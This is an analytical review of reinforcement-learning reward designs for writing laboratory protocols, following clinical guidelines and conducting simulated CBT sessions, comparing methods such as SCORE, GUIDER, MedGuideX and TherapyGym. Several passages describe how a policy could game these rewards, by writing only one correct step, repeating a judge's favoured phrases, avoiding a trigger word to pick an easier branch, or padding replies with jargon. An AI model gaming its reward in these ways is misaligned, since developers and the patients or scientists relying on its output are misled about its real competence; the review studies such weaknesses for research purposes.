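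The protocol without lysis would fail for the same reason, yet it earns 83%. The order term doesn't penalize omissions, and the detail score averages over matched steps only, so a missing step doesn't lower it directly. Only the count term and a small position penalty reflect the omission. SCORE also doesn't distinguish essential steps from minor ones, and three harmless extra steps lower the reward more than leaving out the step on which the whole extraction depends.

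### What each part of the reward changed

Thoth's training had three stages. The first was further pretraining on protocol text. The second was SFT on about 300,000 examples, mostly from BioProBench, an existing collection of protocol tasks. The third was RL with GRPO on about 10,000 prompts, with five rollouts each. Adding RL raised the average of five "executability" measures by 11.1 points, but the average of the text-similarity measures by only 4.2. Skipping the pretraining stage lowered performance by 1.4 points overall.

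On the paper's 600-question test, Thoth averaged 52.1 across all measures, compared with 34.3 for Qwen3-8B before training and 48.4 for ChatGPT-4o, the best of the other companies' models. Thoth's actions matched the reference sequence exactly in 25.5% of answers, slightly more than ChatGPT-4o's 24.0%. When the reference had four or more actions, Thoth's exact-match rate was 10.4%.

GPT-5 averaged 32.8, lower than the untrained 8-billion-parameter model. It seems unlikely that GPT-5 knew less about laboratory work. Only 19% of its answers had the same number of steps as the reference, so it probably divided the work differently, which lowers its score even when the science is right.

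Sun and colleagues then repeated the RL stage with different rewards:

| Reward used in RL | BLEU | Same number of steps | Exact order | Order-Tau | Details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCORE | 43.6 | 53.0 | 25.5 | 73.3 | 46.6 |
| Text similarity only | 45.5 | 44.5 | 21.5 | 52.4 | 38.7 |
| No step-count term | 43.1 | 10.0 | 6.8 | 51.8 | 43.7 |
| No step-count term or length penalty | 42.5 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 34.2 | 45.4 |
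| No order term | 37.3 | 33.3 | 12.8 | 48.0 | 40.9 |

BLEU measures how many short word sequences an answer shares with the reference. Rewarding BLEU and two similar measures raised BLEU by about two points but lowered all the measures of steps, order and detail. This is to be expected, because swapping two sentences in a protocol changes only the word sequences that cross a sentence boundary. BLEU therefore barely falls even when the new order makes the protocol fail.

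The drop in Order-Tau from 73.3 to 52.4 probably means that the model found two of the right actions less often, not that text similarity damaged their order. Order-Tau counts how many pairs of matched actions are in the right order and how many are in the wrong order. But by the paper's definition, the matching procedure keeps only actions that are already in the right order, so the measure is 1 whenever at least two actions match and 0 otherwise. Exact order fell by only four points. A more tolerant measure, based on the longest run of actions in the reference's order (gaps allowed), fell further, from 75.3 to 63.4.

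Removing the step-count term hurt performance the most, probably because the formula then gives full marks to a protocol that contains only a correct first step. Its order counts as a shortened version of the reference order, and its only matched step is perfect. Each additional step could introduce a mistake, so the safest policy is to write very little.

The results fit this explanation. Without either the step-count term or the length penalty, only about a third of answers contained two or more matching actions, yet the detail score hardly fell. METEOR, a text measure that gives heavy weight to covering the whole reference, dropped from 47.4 to 21.1. BLEU stayed within about a point of its original value, so someone tracking only BLEU would have missed the collapse. Sun and colleagues describe the outputs of these runs as either incomplete or too long, so brevity may not fully explain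 the results.

### Agreement with a reference and success in the laboratory

The five executability measures come from the same scheme as the reward, so a model trained on SCORE should do well on them. The detail measure is identical to SCORE's detail term, and the step measure depends only on whether the two protocols have the same number of steps. The results show that RL can optimize these rules without losing text similarity, but they can't show that a scientist could carry out the protocols.

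The paper reports no laboratory test and no blind rating of Thoth's answers by experts. The doctoral students reviewed training and test data, and the researchers chose the examples of good and bad answers. Thoth also improved by an average of 10.9 points on general biomedical question sets that don't use SCORE, but those sets test knowledge and reasoning rather than protocol writing. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that SCORE does not capture dependencies between steps.

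One of the paper's examples contains an error that an expert check might find. A user preparing a faecal transplant for mice has a cloudy liquid that keeps clogging the needle, and wants to clear it without losing live microbes. Thoth's reasoning recommends a 0.2 µm filter to remove "remaining bacteria and debris while preserving viability". Laboratories use filters of that size to sterilize liquids, so it would remove most of the bacteria that the transplant is supposed to deliver. SCORE requires a reasoning section but does not check its content.

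The reference can also be too narrow. Another example asks how to fix and stain small clusters of cells for microscopy, but none of the reference's four steps adds a stain. Grok 4's answer has 13 steps and uses antibodies and a fluorescent dye, and Sun and colleagues present it as a case of overthinking. They may be right if the original protocol needed only fixation, but the question asked for staining. The count term would also give zero to any answer with six or more steps, regardless of their content.

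Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026) point out in *BioPRM* that a protocol can differ from a reference and still be valid. They trained a checker to judge each step from the experiment's aim and the rest of the protocol, without seeing a reference. One of their labels marks steps that rely on something an earlier step failed to provide, the kind of error SCORE handles worst. On 2,649 test protocols, the checker found 70% of the faulty steps and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the sound ones. These faults were constructed deliberately, and a model in training might make different ones or learn to make those the checker misses.

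Other groups have used more evidence from real laboratories. Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench-Protocol*, built 149 test tasks from changes that scientists had made to published protocols during their own experiments. A weighted rubric grades each answer, and domain experts reviewed the tasks. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) combines expert rubrics with checks on laboratory devices and real experiments. Its system, ProtoPilot, wrote code that passed the checks for Opentrons laboratory robots 88.2% of the time, compared with 32.4% for an existing tool, OpenTrons-AI. Checks like these are much too slow and expensive to run on every rollout, but they could test a model after it has been trained with a reward that is quick to compute, such as SCORE.

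### Learning the format before the content

SCORE uses gates to make format a precondition. Hu and Wu (2025), in *RL-Struct*, add a format reward to a content reward and let training sort out the order. They trained Qwen3-4B to write cooking recipes as JSON, a standard data format with named fields. Their reward has five terms:

- validity, weight 1.0: a program can parse the output;
- structure, weight 1.0: all required field names are present;
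- format, weight 0.5: the output has the usual markers of a code block;
- correctness, weight 0.5: the content shares words with a reference recipe;
- length, weight 0.1: a small penalty for output that is too short or too long.

The validity reward rose quickly during the first 100 training steps, and correctness improved mainly over the next 150, although the two phases were not scheduled. GRPO's group comparison may explain this. Early in training, some rollouts parse and others don't, which changes the reward by 1.0, while a gap of 0.2 in word overlap changes it by only 0.1. Once every rollout in a group parses, the validity term adds the same amount to each and cancels out when GRPO subtracts the mean. Differences in content then determine which rollouts the update reinforces. Hu and Wu suggest a similar mechanism but did not measure the gradients that would confirm it.

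The trained model produced valid JSON in 92.1% of cases, compared with 72.1% after SFT. Its content score rose from 80.0 to 84.5. That score is 40% word overlap, which is similar to the reward, and 60% ratings by GPT-4-Turbo, which was not used in training.

Each format term improved the specific property it rewarded. Removing the validity term lowered the share of valid outputs to 68.3%. Removing the structure term left 90.5% of outputs valid, but the share with the correct structure fell from 89.7% to 45.6% because many recipes lacked required fields such as the steps. The paper misnames GRPO and gives two different figures for one baseline, so its exact numbers may be unreliable.

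A reward may not be the best way to enforce a format. Hu and Wu also tested Outlines, a tool that, as the model writes, blocks any token that would break the required format. It produced valid JSON every time without further training, but at about a sixth of the speed. Such tools can't make the content of a step correct, so a reward for content is harder to replace.

### Steps that depend on earlier steps

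Many procedures contain instructions of the form "first do this, then that" or "if this holds, do that". A plain average of the scores for each step ignores this logic. *LSRIF* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces a reward that accounts for it. Each instruction in the training data comes with a list of requirements, each scored 1 or 0. A program scores the requirements it can check, such as length or keywords, and a trained reward model scores softer ones, such as tone. Only the rule for combining the scores is therefore fully mechanical.

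When the requirements are independent, the reward is their average. In a sequence, every failure reduces the credit for all later steps:

$$R_{\text{seq}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i \prod_{j<i} \gamma^{\,1-r_j}$$

Here $r_i$ is the verdict on step $i$, and $\gamma$ is 0.5, so each failure halves the value of every later step. Suppose a response fails one step of a three-step instruction. A plain average gives 0.67 whichever step fails. The sequential reward also gives 0.67 if the last step fails, but only 0.33 if the first one does. SCORE barely distinguishes these cases in the five-step protein example, giving 0.82 of the maximum when the first step is left out and 0.87 when the last is.

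A stricter rule than halving would give no reward for advice that follows a missed danger sign, but Ren and colleagues found that smaller values of $\gamma$ suppressed the reward too much. The halving rule also assumes that a later step always depends on all the earlier ones. In a real protocol, labelling the tubes may come first without the rest of the experiment depending on it.

For a conditional instruction, the reward counts only the branch that applies. This stops a model from earning credit by partly following both branches, such as giving the same parent home-care advice and an emergency referral. But in the published formula, the condition depends on the model's own output, such as whether it contains the word "error", so the model could choose the easier branch by avoiding the word. In a clinical guideline, the condition is a fact about the patient, so the reward program would have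 to get it from the test case.

Ren and colleagues compared the logical reward with plain averaging on Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, and CFBench covers a wider range of requirements.

| Training | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7 | 36.0 |
| SFT on answers from GPT-4.1 | 65.1 | 40.0 |
| RL with plain averaging | 68.6 | 42.0 |
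| RL with the logical reward | 71.5 | 47.0 |

RL with plain averaging produced more than half of the total improvement on both tests. The logical reward added another 2.9 and 5.0 points, but the overall scores don't show whether this gain came from sequences and conditions. The paper also tests instructions that combine and nest sequences and conditions, and the trained models do better on these than the untrained ones. However, it doesn't report how a model trained with plain averaging does on the same instructions, so it is unclear whether the logic in the reward improved the model's ability to follow the logic of a procedure.

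## Rewarding a decision path when several paths are valid

SCORE and LSRIF both assume that someone has written down the right steps for each case. Clinical cases often have more than one right set of steps. Suppose a parent phones about a six-week-old baby who has a temperature of 38.2°C and is grunting. One nurse asks for the age and temperature, finds a red sign in the NICE table, and arranges for a clinician to see the baby within two hours. Another nurse hears the grunting, which is also a red sign, and makes the same arrangement. Both have followed the guideline, but a reward that compares their steps with a single reference would give one of them a lower score.

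In *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning*, Bhatt and Zitnik (2026) call this problem path multiplicity. They define a path as the sequence of clinical conditions, decisions and actions behind an answer. In their chest pain example, a British and a Brazilian guideline recommend the same blood test for heart damage after different sequences of checks.

They also describe a path–answer gap, where a model can get the whole path right and still choose the wrong answer. One of their cases is a 72-year-old woman whose lung cancer has returned after treatment and who can no longer fully look after herself. The path has two steps: the cancer has relapsed after drug treatment, and her general condition is poor. Three of the seven answer options are then forms of palliative care. One offers nothing further, one adds possible treatment with a single chemotherapy drug or radiotherapy,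 and one adds a wider choice of treatments. Only the option with a single drug or radiotherapy counts as correct.

### How GUIDER scores a path

Bhatt and Zitnik's method, GUIDER, uses one language model with two prompts. With the controller prompt, the model proposes several paths for a case. With the policy prompt, it writes one path of its own and then an answer, without access to the controller's proposals. Each training case comes with one annotated reference path. The path score takes three steps to compute:

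1. Each controller path $m$ gets a coverage score $s_m$, the share of the reference's steps that it contains.
2. The coverage scores become weights $w_m$, which add up to 1 and strongly favour high coverage.
3. The word overlap $J_m$ between the policy's path and each controller path is the number of distinct words they share, divided by the number of distinct words in either.

The score for the policy's path is then

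$$R_{\text{proc}} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\, s_m\, J_m \qquad \text{with} \qquad w_m = \frac{e^{s_m/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

and the whole reward is

$$R = R_{\text{ans}} + \lambda\, R_{\text{ans}}\, R_{\text{proc}}$$

$R_{\text{ans}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a path earns credit only if the answer is correct. In the main experiments, $M$ is 4, $\tau$ is 0.2 and $\lambda$ is 0.2.

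Take an invented case whose reference path has four steps. Rollout A follows the reference in slightly different words. Rollout B follows another guideline that is equally valid but shares only one step with the reference. Both give the correct answer. (GUIDER also multiplies coverage by a scaling factor, which is 1 here.)

| Controller path | Coverage | Weight | Overlap with A | Overlap with B |
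|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four reference steps | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Three reference steps | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Two reference steps | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| The other guideline's path | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The path score is 0.52 for A and 0.09 for B, so their rewards are 1.10 and 1.02. A rollout with the wrong answer gets 0 regardless of its path score.

GUIDER therefore lowers the reward much more for a different path than for different wording or small omissions. In this example, the controller proposed B's path, but the proposal had almost no influence because its weight depends on a single reference. GRPO can then penalize B, depending on the other two rollouts in the group. If they are wrong, A gets an advantage of +1.07 and B gets +0.92, so the update reinforces both. If they are correct and also earn 1.02, A gets +1.73 and B gets −0.58, so the update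 makes B less likely even though it reached the correct answer by a valid path.

The controller's proposals are useful only if it has learned the guidelines. Training therefore combines the GRPO loss with an ordinary imitation loss on the reference path, which has a weight of 1. The controller and the policy share all their parameters, so this loss changes the policy too.

### How much came from imitation

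Bhatt and Zitnik trained the open model Qwen3-14B in several ways and tested it on MedGUIDE, a set of multiple-choice cancer cases with annotated guideline paths. They measured accuracy with a weighted score for the chosen answers and adherence with a score that GPT-5.4 gave to the written paths.

| Training | Accuracy | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 47.2 |
| SFT on answers | 78.0 | 53.1 |
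| SFT on answers, then RL on answers | 80.1 | 54.5 |
| SFT on answers and paths | 64.0 | 71.3 |
| SFT on answers and paths, then RL on both | 68.2 | 71.6 |
| GUIDER | 82.5 | 73.5 |

Imitation produced most of the adherence gain. SFT on answers and paths raised adherence by 24.1 points, while GUIDER's total gain over the untrained model was 26.3 points. RL with a path reward added only 0.3 points after SFT on the same paths.

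Even the last two points may come from GUIDER's imitation loss rather than the path reward. GUIDER starts from the model with SFT on answers only, but the imitation loss trains the shared parameters on reference paths at every update. Bhatt and Zitnik don't report a run that keeps this loss and sets $\lambda$ to 0, which would show what the path reward adds.

RL added only 0.3 points after SFT had already taught the policy to write paths like the references. The gain may have been small because the policy already matched the references about as well as this reward could teach it to. That seems more likely than the paper's explanation, which is a version of the cold-start argument.

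GUIDER's advantage in accuracy is much clearer. SFT on answers and paths was 14 points less accurate than SFT on answers alone, and RL recovered only 4 of those points. Bhatt and Zitnik attribute the drop to the path–answer gap. The SFT loss may also have contributed, as it did in the housing-law experiment. The answer is a single letter, so if a path takes 50 tokens, the letter is only about 2% of what the model learns to reproduce. GUIDER avoids this because its main reward is for the answer, and the path can add at most a fifth to that reward.

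GUIDER also did better with several controller paths than with one. Its accuracy was 77.1 and its adherence 70.2 with one path, compared with 82.5 and 73.5 with four, and 82.3 and 74.5 with eight. Bhatt and Zitnik take this as support for allowing several valid paths, but a simpler explanation is that a single sampled path may miss most of the reference, in which case even a perfect policy path gets little reward. With four samples, at least one is more likely to be close to the reference, which then gets more weight. Running the same joint training with the reference as the only comparison path would help to separate the two explanations.

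### Word overlap and the adherence score

The overlap measure ignores word order and discards common words and anything of one or two characters. This is a serious weakness in oncology. "Performance status 1" and "performance status 3" count as identical, although the number can determine whether a patient is fit for chemotherapy. "No liver metastases" also counts the same as "liver metastases", but "poor performance status" and "too frail for chemotherapy" score 0 because they share no words.

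A policy could exploit the word-overlap reward by learning the phrases the controller uses most often, which should be easy when both use the same parameters. Padding the path with extra words wouldn't help much, since each unmatched word lowers the overlap. The gate also withholds any reward from a good-looking path if its answer is wrong. Bhatt and Zitnik acknowledge that word overlap can miss equivalent clinical statements and suggest matching by meaning instead.

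The adherence scores from the judge, GPT-5.4, partly check whether the policy only learned to repeat phrases. The scores are not used in the path reward, and the judge is told to compare meaning and order, so a policy that only repeated phrases would probably have lost adherence. But the judge compares each path with a single reference path and is told not to credit guideline-like statements that don't match a step in it. A valid alternative may therefore score badly in the evaluation as well as in training. The judge also receives the correct answer and the model's answer, which could influence its score, although it is told to focus on the path. No clinicians graded the paths.

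The scale of the adherence score is also unclear. The text and the judge's instructions describe a score from 0 to 5, but the tables report values between about 41 and 75. If the tables show the average multiplied by 20, which is only a guess, GUIDER scored 3.7 out of 5 and SFT on answers and paths scored 3.6. The ranking would be the same, but a gain of 0.1 on a five-point scale sounds much less impressive than 2.2 points.

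Results outside cancer care were weaker. On RealMedQA, where a judge compares the model's path with a NICE recommendation, GUIDER raised the average score from 1.6 to 1.9 out of 5. The rubric defines 2 as "weakly related, with important missing or unsupported components". GPT-5.6-Sol, which had no such training, scored 2.8, although GUIDER had beaten it on MedGUIDE by more than 12 points in accuracy and 6 in adherence. Much of what GUIDER learned may therefore be specific to its training data, which is mainly about cancer.

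### Putting the path in the examples and rewarding the answer

*MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) leaves the path out of the reward. It uses GPT-5.4 to turn recommendations from 841 guideline documents into decision trees, then converts the trees into 2,793 small programs. Given a patient's details, a program returns the recommended action and the branch that led to it. GPT-5.4 writes the branch out as reasoning, and SFT trains the model on the result. In the RL stage, a correct action earns 1, a wrong one 0, and an unreadable response −1.

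The programs also produce counterfactual examples, in which changing one patient detail changes the recommended action. These help teach a model the conditions for each action, because a model that ignores the changed detail gives the wrong answer. The final version uses them only for SFT.

The 9-billion-parameter version raised average accuracy on four medical benchmarks from 53.3 to 58.9. RL contributed more than imitation here, unlike in GUIDER's adherence results. On a benchmark of difficult diagnoses, SFT alone added 2.1 points, RL alone added 6.2, and the two together added 8.7. However, these scores measure final answers, not whether the model followed a guideline to reach them.

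Shen and colleagues tested this separately with guidelines kept out of training. The models received the relevant guideline passage and 100 cases, each in three versions: the original, one with a changed detail that should alter the action, and one with a changed detail that should not. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the cases and the answer key. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-5.4 mini judged whether each response identified the decisive facts, applied the right rule with any exceptions, and derived the correct action. They also gave credit for equivalent valid paths.

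| Measure | Before training | MedGuideX |
|---|---|---|
| Correct action | 58.7% | 68.3% |
| Correct action with a valid path, GPT-5.4 mini | 51.8% | 58.9% |
| Correct action with a valid path, GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.2% | 60.1% |
| Original and altered action both correct | 35% | 51% |

About one in eight of MedGuideX's correct actions lacked a valid path, roughly the same proportion as before training. Training therefore increased the number of correct actions with valid paths, but did not make a correct action noticeably more likely to have one. A medical expert agreed with 47 of 50 sampled verdicts by GPT-6.1 Sol, so these path scores are better supported than most, although the expert did not check the answer key.

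Shen and colleagues also tried adding a path reward. Starting from the same SFT model, they had GPT-5.4 mini judge whether the reasoning agreed with a retrieved guideline, and added its score to the answer reward. Accuracy declined on all four benchmarks, and the average fell from 58.9 to 56.2. Unlike GUIDER, this reward gives credit for a good path even when the answer is wrong, which may have weakened the incentive to answer correctly. Retrieval may also have sometimes supplied the wrong guideline. The published results don't include path scores for this version, so it may have followed guidelines more closely despite its lower accuracy.

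Their audit of the counterfactual examples indicates roughly how often a single reference can be too strict. In each example, the model must infer one hidden fact about the patient from the guideline's original recommendation, then predict the new recommendation after another fact changes. Among 4,623 examples with a yes-or-no hidden fact, both values fitted the evidence in 1,123, or about a quarter. The published reward code accepts only the value that the generator happened to pick, so it would reject the other value even when it led to the same correct recommendation.

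The programs can be wrong too. One could recommend both a clean-catch urine sample and a catheter for a child, even though the guideline calls for a catheter only if a reliable clean catch isn't possible. Shen and colleagues found this error in a targeted check, so it doesn't show how common such mistakes are.

### Judging steps in other ways

MRPO, a method for questions about medical images (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026, *Breaking Failure Cascades*), uses GPT-5-mini to check each step, one sentence at a time. A sentence passes if it agrees with a reference explanation or helps to derive the correct answer, so it can depart from the reference and still count as valid. But mentioning the correct answer is also enough to pass, so a model could satisfy the check by repeating a correct diagnosis in every sentence.

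Every rollout's reward includes its share of valid steps. MRPO then adjusts the advantages of individual steps only when the answer is wrong, whereas GUIDER gives path credit only when the answer is right. If the rollout's advantage is $A$, the tokens in an invalid step $k$ out of $K$ get

$$-\exp\left(1-\frac{k-1}{K-1}\right)|A|$$

and the tokens in a valid step get $+|A|$. With five steps, an invalid first step gets a penalty of 2.72 times $|A|$, while an invalid last step gets 1 times $|A|$. Jung and colleagues chose this design because rollouts that went wrong early usually continued to go wrong. It also lets the policy learn from the good steps in a failed answer, which GUIDER's reward can't do.

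With MRPO, the share of first errors that occurred in the first 40% of the reasoning fell from 58.6% to 13.4%, compared with 21.6% for ordinary GRPO. GPT-5-mini assessed these errors and was also the judge during training, so the figures may overstate the improvement. Average answer accuracy was only 0.4 to 1.1 points higher with MRPO than with GRPO on the four models tested.

CRPO, the training method in *Clinical-R1* (Gu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), rewards the form of clinical reasoning. It gives 10 points for the correct answer, 1 for separating intuitive from analytical reasoning under the required tags, 0.5 for a conclusion that refers back to the analysis, and up to 0.5 for staying on topic. None of these rewards depends on whether the reasoning follows a guideline. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-5 assessed the reasoning by counting features such as references to the patient's findings.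 On one exam benchmark, these references rose from 2.3 per answer with GRPO to 5.5 with CRPO. The format reward encourages something close to this, and Gu and colleagues say that human evaluation is still necessary.

Bhatt and Zitnik compared GUIDER with both methods and with FaithMed, which scores reasoning and evidence searches against criteria that clinicians designed. All four used Qwen3-14B:

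| Method | Accuracy | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| CRPO | 75.3 | 70.4 |
| FaithMed | 77.8 | 66.9 |
| MRPO | 79.2 | 67.5 |
| GUIDER | 82.5 | 73.5 |

CRPO has the highest adherence of the three older methods, which is odd because its reward has the least to do with clinical content. All three score at least 12 points higher than RL on answers alone. Some of these differences may come from the data or the checkpoint that each method started with, which the paper describes only as the same "when applicable". The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that GUIDER's complete training recipe works on this benchmark than that its reward is better.

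Some evidence also suggests that a single reference path does not have to make a model rigid. *RLKD* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) trained smaller models on mathematics, using DeepSeek-R1's solutions as references. Its path reward compares the student's choice of sub-problem with the reference's at each step, in order, and stops at the first difference. A student that starts with a different but valid sub-problem therefore gets no path reward, which is even stricter than the step-by-step comparison in Supervised Reinforcement Learning. Yet the student's solutions became more varied during training, as measured by text embeddings, and it scored 52.8 on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 49.8 for ordinary GRPO. The reward for correct answers had equal weight and applied to any successful path, which may have preserved alternative paths. However, the result may not carry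 over from mathematics to clinical guidelines, and varied text is only indirect evidence of varied methods.

### Rewarding the choice of evidence

Some procedures prescribe which evidence to examine, and a program can check compliance without judging any prose. *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (Lee, Yates and colleagues, 2026) studied how experts decide whether a gene causes a disease. The Clinical Genome Resource, which maintains a database of these decisions, has a standard procedure that sorts experimental evidence into categories and ends in a rating from "no known disease relationship" to "definitive". In the paper's system, a supervisor model reads the abstracts of relevant articles and decides which of six specialist models should examine which article. It then uses their reports to choose a rating.

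The reward is the average of an outcome term and a process term:

$$R_{\text{out}} = 4\,(1-0.5\,d) \qquad R_{\text{proc}} = 8F^3-4$$

Here $d$ is the number of levels between the model's rating and the experts' rating. $F$ is the F1 score of the supervisor's calls, which falls when the supervisor makes unnecessary calls or omits necessary ones. Each malformed call subtracts another 0.5 from the process term. Cubing $F$ keeps the reward for partial success low. For example, an F1 of 0.5 gives a process reward of −3 on a scale from −4 to 4.

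This hybrid reward has no gate. A correct rating with no correct calls earns 0, while perfect calls followed by a rating two levels off earn 2. GUIDER's reward would rank them in the opposite order. The hybrid's ranking is reasonable here because the task's purpose is to document the evidence, so ignoring it is a serious failure. That ranking would be harder to defend in an emergency, where a wrong decision can harm the patient even if the clinician reached it carefully.

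Lee and colleagues tested the system on 220 gene–disease pairs from expert panels whose work had not appeared in training. With a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 as the supervisor, the results were:

| Training of the supervisor | Correct rating | Exactly the right calls | F1 of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.195 | 0.105 | 0.504 |
| RL with outcome reward | 0.732 | 0.082 | 0.479 |
| RL with hybrid reward | 0.732 | 0.455 | 0.588 |

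The outcome reward nearly quadrupled the number of correct ratings while the calls got slightly worse. A model can get more ratings right without making better calls if, for example, some ratings are much more common than others. The hybrid reward gave the same accuracy as the outcome reward, with more than five times as many perfect sets of calls. The paper's abstract reports an accuracy of 0.750 for the hybrid, but its tables show that figure for this model only when the specialist models also had SFT. Across three model sizes, with and without specialists, the hybrid gave more correct ratings than the outcome reward in four of six comparisons, tied in one and did worse in one.

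This is stronger evidence for a process reward than GUIDER's results, because the two RL runs differ only in their reward, and the reward compares calls with expert records instead of relying on a judge's opinion. The untrained supervisor had an F1 of 0.504, so RL had many partly correct attempts to build on without an imitation stage. The reward treats the calls as an unordered set, so it doesn't penalize a supervisor for consulting the right evidence in a different order. But it penalizes consulting useful evidence that the experts didn't record, and even after training, more than half of the supervisor's sets of calls differed from the experts' in some way.

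## Rewards for whole conversations with simulated clients and patients

In a conversation, the assistant has to ask for many of the facts it needs, whereas the gene–disease supervisor could read every abstract before it chose a specialist. A parent who phones about a fever may not mention the baby's age until asked, and the right next step depends on it. Stored transcripts are of limited use for RL here, because they contain no replies to questions the original nurse never asked. Developers therefore have another language model play the parent, client or patient.

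A judge also has to read the whole session, because single replies don't always show whether the assistant is following the procedure. In a session of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people examine and change unhelpful thoughts and habits, the therapist agrees an agenda with the client, works through it and sets homework. A reply may be warm and sensible but still be the fourth in a row that ignores the agenda. Because the judge gives one score for the whole session, the training algorithm must have some way to divide the credit among the replies.

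### How TherapyGym runs and scores a session

In *TherapyGym*, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, as a CBT therapist. Another small model, Gemma3-4B, plays the client from a profile with a personal history, core beliefs such as "I am unlovable", coping habits and a current problem. The researchers instructed it to be hesitant, reveal deeper concerns gradually and keep replies short. They expanded an existing set of 106 profiles to 13,093 for training. Each session has ten turns, five from each side, which they consider roughly equivalent to 10 to 15 minutes of online therapy.

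Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the training judge, reads the finished session and applies the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS), which supervisors use to rate human therapists. The scale covers 11 skills, each scored from 0 to 6. On agenda setting, for example, a therapist scores 0 for having no agenda, 2 for a vague or incomplete one, and 4 for agreeing with the client on specific problems. A 6 also requires the therapist to set priorities and follow the agenda. The judge then answers four yes-or-no safety questions: whether the therapist gave medical advice, failed to address a crisis, failed to address abuse, or failed to address serious problems with daily functioning.

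To check the judge, two CBT practitioners on the research team gave 993 ratings to 116 simulated dialogues. On the 23 dialogues that both rated, they agreed too little about two skills, guided discovery (helping clients reach their own conclusions) and the application of CBT techniques, so the team dropped these skills from the reward. With so few shared dialogues, the choice of skills is uncertain. Agreement on guided discovery was 0.23 on a scale where 1 is perfect, with a margin of error of 0.45 either way.

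The judge's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.56 with the practitioners' scores, about the same as the 0.58 between the two practitioners. On safety, the judge flagged 21 of the 26 dialogues in which a practitioner saw an unaddressed risk of harm, but also 31 of the 71 in which the practitioner saw none.

The reward for a dialogue $d$ is

$$R(d) = \sum_{i \in S} w_i\,\frac{\text{CTRS}_i(d)}{6} \;-\; \sum_{j=1}^{4} \lambda_j\, \mathbf{1}_j(d)$$

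Here $S$ is the set of nine retained skills, and $\mathbf{1}_j(d)$ is 1 if the judge reports violation $j$ and 0 otherwise. Every skill weight $w_i$ is 1 and every penalty $\lambda_j$ is 0.1.

GRPO compares four sessions with the same client profile and, as usual, gives all the policy's tokens in a session the same advantage. If the therapist overlooks a hint of suicidal thoughts in its second reply but assigns excellent homework in its last, training makes both replies more likely or both less likely. A variant called T²-GRPO also assigns credit to individual turns. The main run needed 17,920 judged sessions and cost about $700 by the paper's estimate, including $576 for the judge.

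### The price of a safety violation

One extra point on one skill adds 1/6, or about 0.17, to the reward, and a safety violation subtracts 0.1. A therapist that ignores a crisis but scores one point higher on its agenda therefore gains about 0.07 overall. Three extra points, out of a possible 54, would outweigh the penalties for all four violations.

Huang and colleagues report that they also tried penalties of 0.2 and 1.0, but that these often made the reward negative early in training and destabilized the updates. Their account of the 0.2 penalty doesn't quite fit the formula. Under the training judge, the untrained model averaged 0.16 across the nine skills, for a total of about 1.4, and committed 1.5 violations per session. A penalty of 0.2 would leave its average reward at 1.1, well above zero.

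The explanation makes more sense if the training code averaged the skills instead of adding them, and the paper describes the reward as a weighted average in one place. The untrained model's reward would then be about 0.01 with a penalty of 0.1, and −0.14 with a penalty of 0.2. One skill point would be worth 0.019, so a violation would cancel more than five skill points. The paper doesn't make clear whether the penalty for a missed crisis is minor or fairly serious.

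A negative reward shouldn't by itself destabilize GRPO, since the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward. The instability more likely arose because larger penalties gave more weight to the judge's safety verdicts, which were often wrong.

Even the small penalty made a large difference. The training judge found violations at an average rate of 0.43 across the four categories after training without the penalty, compared with 0.13 after training with it and 0.38 before training. The model failed to address a crisis in 70% of sessions after training without the penalty, 10% after training with it, and 60% before training. So a model can become much better at agendas, feedback and homework without becoming any better at responding to danger. The penalty didn't reduce skill, as the average skill score was 0.59 with it and 0.53 without.

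### Testing the gains beyond the training judge

The two practitioners also rated sessions from before and after training without knowing which were which. The average skill score they gave rose from 0.15 to 0.57, or from 0.9 to 3.4 on the original scale, where 3 is satisfactory. The average violation rate fell from 0.38 to 0.20. The practitioners still found an unaddressed crisis in about a fifth of the trained model's sessions, down from half, and failures to address abuse did not decline.

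Several other checks gave similar results:

| Who scored the sessions | Sessions before + after | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training judge | 20 + 20 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| The team's two practitioners | 20 + 20 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| One outside clinician | 10 + 10 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| o3-mini | 30 + 30 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30 + 30 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| Training judge, client from Consistent MI | 20 + 20 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
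| Training judge, client from SimPatient | 20 + 20 | 0.16 | 0.62 |

The last two rows use client simulators that were not used in the model's training, and average all 11 skills instead of nine. Judges disagree considerably about how bad the untrained model was, but they all find a large improvement. The outside clinician is the most independent human check, although one person rating 20 sessions is a small sample. The reported standard deviation among the ten sessions with the untrained model is also strangely small, at 0.012. It would mean that nearly all of their totals were within a point of each other out of 54, so the figure may be a standard error.

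Another test looked for a crude form of reward hacking. The researchers took 320 sessions and inserted CBT jargon into two or three of the therapist's replies, which raised the average number of CBT terms from 1.9 to 6.4. The training judge's score barely moved, from 0.232 to 0.228. Lengthening the same replies without adding jargon gave a score of 0.227. This rules out the simplest tricks, but RL can try thousands of variations and find subtler ones that the researchers didn't test.

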